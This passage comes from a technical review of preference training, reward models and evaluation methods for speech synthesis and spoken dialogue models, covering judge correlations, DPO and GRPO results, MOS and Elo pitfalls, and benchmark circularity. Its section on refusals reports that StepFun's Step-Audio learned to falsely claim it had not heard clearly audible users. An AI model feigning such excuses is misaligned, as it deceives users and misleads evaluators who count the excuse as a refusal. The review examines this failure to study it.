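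The judge's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.776 when it received the correct description of the user, and at 0.723 when the classifiers supplied the description. OpenAI's gpt-audio, which judged the recordings directly, reached 0.618. But the judge reached 0.757 with no information about how the reply sounded, so most of its agreement with the experts came from the reply's wording.

Results for four synthesizers that spoke identical replies support the same conclusion. The experts' average scores ranged from 3.97 for the flattest system to 4.47 for the most expressive, a gap of 0.50 points, while the judge's scores differed by only 0.19. The experts gave three end-to-end voice models, which often chose unsuitable words, scores between 2.68 and 2.91. Training a model on such a judge's scores therefore rewards fitting words more than better delivery.

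Yang and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio, an open voice model, first on demonstrations and then with GRPO. The full judge was too slow, so they trained a smaller model on its scores for 320,000 responses and used that as the reward:

| System | Average score (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio before training | 2.35 |
| Separate recogniser, text model and synthesizer, ignoring tone | 3.18 |
| Kimi-Audio after demonstrations | 3.96 |
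| Kimi-Audio after GRPO | 4.38 |
| Text model and synthesizer given the correct tone | 4.73 |

The demonstrations account for most of the improvement. GRPO mainly reduced the number of hours of demonstrations needed. Training on 20 hours with GRPO gave better results than training on 100 hours without it. With only five hours, GRPO added nothing, because the model produced too few good responses to train a reliable reward model. The scores in the table favour GRPO because they come from a version of the judge that supplied the reward, but the team reports that human ratings also rose by more than 10%.

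Some of the benchmark's criteria for a fitting reply are also contestable. In one test, a model asked about gym clothes should make different suggestions if the speaker sounds female, but some users may not want a model to infer their gender from their voice. A reward based on this test would train the model to infer it anyway.

### Spoken manner and conversational style

A spoken reply can have suitable content and still sound as if it were read from a script. *SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on whole conversations to detect two causes of this. To teach the model how human speech sounds, the paper pairs a human recording with a synthetic version of the same words and always labels the recording as preferred. To teach it conversational style, the paper pairs a dialogue in formal written language with a version that has fillers, fragments and similar features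 of speech. The same synthesizer speaks both versions, and the conversational one is always labelled as preferred.

Each kind of pair therefore isolates one quality, and a prompt tells the reward model which one to judge. It learns with the Bradley–Terry formula and an added term that keeps the scores near zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + \lambda\,(r_w + r_l)^2$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected versions, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. Without that term, the average score of the chosen versions drifted to about 5.

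| Accuracy (%) | Human or synthetic speech | Conversational or written style |
|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1 | 98.0 |
| SpeechJudge | 54.4 | 55.2 |

Conversational style is easy for general models, probably because they can recognise it from the words. The first column is harder to interpret because SDiaReward may have learned what makes a delivery expressive, or it may have become very good at detecting synthetic speech. Lu and colleagues argue for the first explanation because SDiaReward's accuracy stayed above 90% on three unfamiliar synthesizers, while a deepfake detector scored only 39% on one of them. But the right answer was always the human recording, so a better detector could have got the same result. A clearer test would compare two human readings, or two synthetic ones, of the same words.

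Matching the labels also does not necessarily mean matching listeners' judgments. In a random sample of 20 pairs, people agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time, with a margin of error of almost 20 points. On 15 pairs that the model got wrong, they agreed with the labels 93.3% of the time, so these were mostly real errors. Lu and colleagues leave using the reward to train a dialogue model to future work.

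*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) builds separate DPO preference pairs for meaning, sound and emotion. For each turn in recorded telephone calls, a model wrote ten replies and then spoke each one in ten ways. The meaning pairs compare different written replies, while the sound and emotion pairs compare readings of the same reply. The emotion pairs use the real speaker's voice as a reference. The full set has 165,700 pairs.

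### Effects on refusals

The Kyutai study measured Moshi's safety before and after preference training using ALERT and XSTest. ALERT tests whether a model responds safely to harmful prompts, and XSTest tests whether it refuses unsafe requests but answers safe ones that may look similar. Moshi's score rose from 80.0% to 85.3% on ALERT and from 61.8% to 70.4% on XSTest. In one example, when a user asked for the best way to break into a house, the original model offered tips and the trained model declined.

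The improvement depended on both the training data and the loss. Training on content-only pairs lowered the XSTest score to 55.4%, even though safety was one of the criteria for finding bad replies. With the same final mix of pairs, SimPO, an alternative to DPO, gave a slightly higher ALERT score of 85.7% but an XSTest score of 60.4%, below the original model's.

XSTest accuracy counts both refusals of safe requests and answers to unsafe ones as errors, so the totals don't show whether the model became too strict or too lenient. ALERT scores rose by a relative 24% for kidnapping and 17% for suicide, but fell by 1% for drugs, where the trained model scored only 0.6 out of 1. All these tests used transcripts, and software decided whether each XSTest answer was a refusal. In the human evaluation, some people pressed Moshi on unsafe topics, but the published ratings don't separate those conversations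 from the rest.

The Chinese company StepFun trained its 2025 voice model, Step-Audio, on feedback from human raters, who judged instruction following, naturalness and safety. Through this training, the model learned to claim that it had not heard the user even when the audio was clear.

A reply that falsely claims not to have heard the user sounds natural and does no harm, so it can do well on two of the three criteria. A reward model can detect the false claim only if it takes both the recording and the reply into account. One remedy is to add pairs in which the audio is clear and a real answer is preferred to the excuse, while keeping examples with noisy audio in which asking the user to repeat the question is preferred. The excuse could also distort the results of a safety test. If a user clearly asks how to make a weapon and the model claims not to have heard, a classifier may count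 the reply as a refusal, although the model has not learned to recognise the request as harmful.

This stage of Step-Audio's training dealt with text answers to spoken questions, and a separate TTS component could then read those answers aloud. The false excuse was therefore a fault in content and provides no evidence of how preference training affects the sound of a voice.

A reward for delivery provides little information about refusals. In SDiaReward's pairs of human and synthetic speech, both versions contain the same words, so the label would be the same whether those words were a refusal of a dangerous request or an answer to it.

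## What listening tests and public rankings show about the trained models

A lower word error rate after training can mean that the speech is clearer, or only that the model has adapted to the speech recogniser used to measure errors. A test is circular when developers grade a model with the same measure they used to train it or to select its training pairs. Many of the reported gains in word error rate, speaker similarity and predicted MOS come from circular tests.

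### Grading with the training measure

Suppose that a scoring program gives each reading the score $s = q + b$, where $q$ is the quality that listeners would hear and $b$ is the program's own error, such as extra credit for slow speech. A developer selects the readings with the highest scores. If $q$ and $b$ are independent and follow bell curves, the share of the gain in $s$ that is a real gain in quality is

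$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

With equal variances, a gain of one point in the score contains only half a point of quality. A second program with the error $b'$ would measure a gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(b,b')}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

points on the same readings. If its errors have nothing to do with the first program's, the result is half a point, which is correct. If the two programs' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.8 points. An independent scoring model therefore helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the training model, and two recognisers may both find slow speech easier. Training can make the problem worse than selection does, because it can produce readings with larger errors in their favour than any in the original sample.

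Tian and colleagues ranked their training pairs by WER, speaker similarity and UTMOS, then repeated the evaluation with three other scoring models. WER improved by 1.5 points with the original recogniser and 1.8 with the new one. Speaker similarity rose by 0.032 with the original model and 0.024 with the new one. Predicted quality rose by 0.43 points on UTMOS but only 0.10 on DNSMOS. The smaller gain is a reason to doubt the larger one, though it does not prove that the model had adapted to UTMOS, because the two predictors may spread their scores differently.

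For AlignDPO, Zhou and colleagues used separate models to identify the attention heads, to build the preference pairs and to count skipped or invented words in the test.

Standard benchmarks can make evaluation circular, because developers who follow them may grade a model with the same speech recogniser that supplied its training rewards, or a closely related one. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) reports that the official protocol for the English part of Seed-TTS-Eval transcribes speech with Whisper-large-v3, and Whisper is also a popular source of rewards.

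Using more measures does not remove the problem. *Voxtral TTS* chose its DPO pairs by WER, speaker similarity, loudness consistency, UTMOSv2 and language model judgments. It still limited training to one pass over the data because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic.

### Scores above those of human recordings

Tian and colleagues' trained model scored higher than human recordings on speaker similarity and UTMOS. The similarity result shows a limit of the metric. The model can copy the speaker's mood and the sound of the microphone and room from the voice sample, while a second recording of the same person may differ in all three. One comparison in *RSE-TTS* (2026) reduces this advantage by measuring similarity to a different recording from the one the model imitated.

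Listeners' rankings of how well systems copy a voice can also differ from the similarity metric's rankings. *LatinX* (2025) presents a multilingual TTS model trained with DPO and reports that listeners strongly preferred its speech for similarity, even though another system had higher automatic scores.

A higher UTMOS score than a recording's is weak evidence of superhuman speech, because UTMOS usually scored an actor's original performance below the alternative.

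Among strong systems, the automatic scores are often too close together to be useful. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate to Differentiate*, tested 11 open TTS models on 100 Chinese sentences. Five or six trained annotators rated each clip, and the team compared the resulting order of the systems with the order from each automatic measure:

| Automatic measure | What listeners rated | Rank correlation, one generation | Rank correlation, average of ten generations |
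|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | Consistency of the voice | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Character accuracy | Accuracy of the content | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| UTMOSv2 | Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| DNSMOS | Naturalness | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With only 11 systems, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be statistically significant. Speaker similarity passes this threshold, but the quality predictors provide almost no information about which system sounds more natural. The standard deviation between systems was just 0.12 for UTMOSv2 and 0.07 for DNSMOS, so a small prediction error can change the order.

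The last column of the table shows the team's remedy. Each model receives its own output as the next voice sample and reads the sentence again, ten times in all. Weaker models deteriorate faster, which spreads out the scores. UTMOSv2's correlation improves most but is still below the threshold. The human ratings are also not fully independent of the automatic scores, because one of the team's reasons for discarding a rating was that it differed greatly from those scores. The team discarded only about 1.2% of ratings, so this probably had little effect.

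### How often researchers asked listeners

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that every paper on speech synthesis include a listening test or justify leaving one out. A good reason might be that too few native speakers are available, or that there is a well-established way to measure the property being studied without one.

As of March 2025, 13 of the 30 works in the systematic review by Broukhim and colleagues used human evaluation. Eleven collected mean opinion scores and two used side-by-side comparisons. The review covers all kinds of audio, so this is not the rate for speech generation. Half of the works are about emotion analysis, where a model labels recordings and often produces nothing for anyone to listen to.

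The review also compares automatic scores with listeners' judgments. For SpeechAlign, WER and speaker similarity were both consistent with those judgments. For Seed-TTS, speaker similarity was inconsistent with them, and their relation to WER was unclear. Speech seemed best when its WER was close to that of human speech, rather than as low as possible.

Most preference training of speech models is more recent than this review, which includes only one of the 20 studies below, SpeechAlign. The fourth column shows whether listeners judged the model both before and after preference training. A dash means the table gives no count.

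| Study | Training signal | Test measures | Listeners compared before and after | Listeners or votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechAlign | Recordings preferred to the model's output | WER, similarity, side-by-side test | Yes | – |
| Tian and colleagues | WER, similarity, UTMOS | The same, then three other scoring models | A draft mentions a test but gives no result | 30 utterances |
| FlexSpeech | People's choices about timing | Error rate, ratings | Yes | At least 10 per sample |
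| EmpDPO | Emphasis detector | Same detector, NISQA, ratings | Yes | 364 listeners |
| F5R-TTS | WER, similarity | Other models for both | No | None |
| CosyVoice 3 | Recogniser that reads tokens | Error rate, similarity, ratings | No, compared model sizes | 10 per sentence |
| SpeechJudge | Human labels or a learned judge | Side-by-side test | Yes | 70 samples |
| GSRM | Learned judge | Side-by-side test | Yes | 5 per pair, 50 prompts |
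| Zhou and colleagues | Errors, similarity, alignment | Separate error detector, listening tests | Yes | About 53 clips per system in the error check |
| Vu and colleagues | Recordings or a stronger synthesizer | WER, similarity, NISQA | No | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Whisper's errors and confidence | Error rate, ratings | Yes | 10 per language |
| Zhong and colleagues | Five computed rewards | Error rate, ratings | Yes | 10 listeners |
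| Shin and colleagues | Whisper's scores, or human choices | CER, Elo | Yes | 27 listeners, 596 votes |
| Han and colleagues | Learned judge of style, correct syllables | Ratings | Yes | 8 listeners |
| RRPO | Emotion classifier | Ratings | Yes | 20 listeners |
| HPRO | Content and emotion rewards | WER, emotional similarity, ratings | Only with the model before fine-tuning | 18 listeners |
| EmphTTS | Emphasis detector, similarity, WER | Different detector, side-by-side test | Yes | 25 sets of answers |
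| Audio8-TTS | WER, similarity, learned judge of prosody | Error rate, similarity, Elo | Yes | Not published |
| Xiang and colleagues | Computed rewards, dialect classifier | Error rate, similarity, side-by-side test | No, compared with an older system | Not published |
| Moshi | A text model's verdicts | Question answering, safety tests, ratings | No, raters read transcripts | 99 conversations per model |

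Thirteen of the 20 studies made the comparison that matters most, but their listening tests are mostly small. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a re-analysis of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a yearly contest for TTS systems, in which the number of significant differences became stable only at around 30 listeners. Of the 13 studies, only EmpDPO clearly had more listeners than that, and it divided them among six languages.

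Even so, listening tests changed the conclusion in several cases. Without them, the monotonous Korean model would count as a success because it had the lowest error rate. The first round of reinforcement learning for Audio8-TTS and Liu and colleagues' version of Llasa would also count as successes, but listeners did not find either model clearly better than before.

### What a MOS means in different tests

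Most of these studies report a MOS, which shifts with the other systems in the test. To measure this shift, Cooper and Yamagishi started with 187 systems rated in an earlier listening test and halved the set four times, each time keeping the systems with the highest original ratings. In total, 200 native English speakers took part.

The last test contained only the top 11, five of which were recordings of people. The lowest-ranked of the 11 scored 1.28 points lower than in the original test, although its audio had not changed. None of the 11 had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but many clips did in this one. Listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, which suggests that they kept some sense of absolute quality.

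Differences between good systems also became easier to detect. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 systems, two differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the last one. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.31, so the original order of the top systems was mostly noise.

A developer who wants to detect the effect of preference training should therefore leave very poor systems out of the test. But the gain will then look larger than it would if they were included, so a rise of 0.2 points in one paper may be a smaller improvement than a rise of 0.1 in another. Starting scores are not comparable across papers either. CosyVoice 2 began at 4.42 in Liu and colleagues' Chinese test and Llasa-8B at 3.68 in Zhong and colleagues' test, but this does not show that CosyVoice 2 was better. Tacotron 2, an older TTS system, had a MOS of 4.53 in its original 2018 paper,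 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi caution that these tests differed in many ways, but better competing systems may explain part of the decline.

### Side-by-side tests and Elo

A direct comparison of the model before and after training avoids most of these problems. Listeners can choose the better clip or, in a comparison MOS test, rate the difference. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes the usual scale, which runs from −3 (A is much worse than B) to +3 (A is much better), and recommends it for small differences that absolute scores may miss. The volume of both clips must be the same, because loudness affects how natural a clip seems.

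Listeners' choices also depend on the question they are asked. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) collected 19,517 judgments from 654 native English speakers in the United States. Each listener heard a caller and then two versions of the agent's reply. One group chose the agent that sounded more like a real person, and the other chose the one they would prefer to talk to. The two groups' answers diverged. A test of naturalness, the usual question in the studies above, therefore can't show which voice customers would rather talk to.

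Side-by-side tests take much more work as systems are added, because $n$ systems form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Five systems form 10 pairs, and 20 systems form 190. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* points to methods that reduce this work by looking for the smallest set of pairs that determines the ranking.

Elo ratings also depend on which systems are compared. Shin and colleagues left out open-source systems because they sounded inadequate in Korean, so a high rating in their vote means that listeners generally preferred a system to the team's own variants and three commercial voices.

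Anand and colleagues used their 120,000 comparisons in Indian languages to find out how many raters a stable ranking needs. They drew smaller samples and compared each sample's ranking with the full one, aiming for a rank correlation of at least 0.95. Ranking seven systems took about 100 raters, and ranking five took about 200. Five systems probably needed more raters because a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.90, below the threshold, while with seven systems it is still 0.96.

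The study's raters made about 63 comparisons each on average, so 100 raters provide about 6,300 votes, ten times as many as in the Korean study. The Indian systems also differed more from one another than two versions of one model usually do. The number of sentences matters too. Rankings of five or seven systems became stable at about 1,000 sentences.

### Public rankings

Public arenas such as TTS Arena rank systems by visitors' votes in blind comparisons. They provide many votes from people outside the company and a direct comparison with competitors, both of which developers' own tests often lack. But nobody controls who votes, in what language or on what equipment.

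Anand and colleagues' ranking has the same form but uses trained raters and fixed sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS came first with a score of 1,129. ElevenLabs v3 (1,056) and Sonic 3 (1,051) were statistically tied behind it. GPT-4o-mini-tts scored 943, and the open model IndicF5 came last with 806. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini's lead over ElevenLabs means that it would win about 60% of comparisons between the two. The order depends on the text, as Speech 2.8 HD was fifth overall but first on a set of stress tests.

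These rankings don't show what preference training contributed, because the systems also differ in size, training data, tokenizer and voice, and companies rarely publish all of these. Gemini could lead because of a round of reinforcement learning, more recordings in Indian languages, or a pleasant default voice. A ranking could isolate the effect only if a developer entered the same model from before and after preference training, with the same voice and settings.

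### The state of the standard test sets

Seed-TTS-Eval remains the most common automatic benchmark for voice cloning. The model receives about three seconds of an unfamiliar voice and a text to read. The ordinary Chinese part has 2,020 utterances and the English part 1,088. Seed-TTS had error rates of 1.12% on Chinese and 2.25% on English. In July 2026, Xiang and colleagues listed Qwen3-TTS at 0.77% on Chinese and 1.24% on English.

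Systems have little room left to improve at this level. If the English sentences average ten words, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about 11 words in the entire test, which the recogniser's mistakes can easily account for. The difficult Chinese sentences still separate systems, with error rates of 7.59% for Seed-TTS and 8.79% for F5R-TTS.

Which model scores best can depend on which version of a competitor is in the table. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) reports an average error rate of 2.92% over the three parts for its pretrained model, lower than every listed competitor. CosyVoice 3 is next at 3.06%, which is close to the 3.05% average of the larger CosyVoice 3 model before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, that larger model's published results average 2.61%, which would have put it first.

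The test sets also differ in how they score similarity. Seed-TTS-Eval uses a version of WavLM, while the hard English part of CV3-Eval, a newer test set from the CosyVoice 3 team, uses ERes2Net. Xiang and colleagues observe that the two models often rank systems differently. Their system was competitive under WavLM and had the highest ERes2Net scores on all three parts of Seed-TTS-Eval. Audio preparation can vary too. *RSE-TTS* cleans the voice samples, trims their silences and evens out their loudness before scoring, so its scores can be compared with each other but not necessarily with official results.

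CV3-Eval covers more languages than Seed-TTS-Eval's Chinese and English, and Anand and colleagues' Indian test set includes sentences that mix in English words. Averages over a language can still hide poor results for some of its speakers. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) used three speaker networks to compare how well TTS systems copy the voices of queer and transgender speakers and those of other people. For Zonos, the copies of queer and transgender voices scored significantly higher for similarity than the other copies on one network, significantly lower on another, and no differently on the third. A developer who used one of these networks as a reward would not know whether training had made the system more or less fair to these speakers.

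Long speech is the largest gap in this evidence. The recordings in the Chinese part of Seed-TTS-Eval last 4 to 12 seconds, and most of the listening tests above used single sentences or short replies. These tests would not show whether a reading style that wins a ten-second comparison becomes tiring over an audiobook chapter, or whether a voice slowly drifts away from the sample it is meant to copy.
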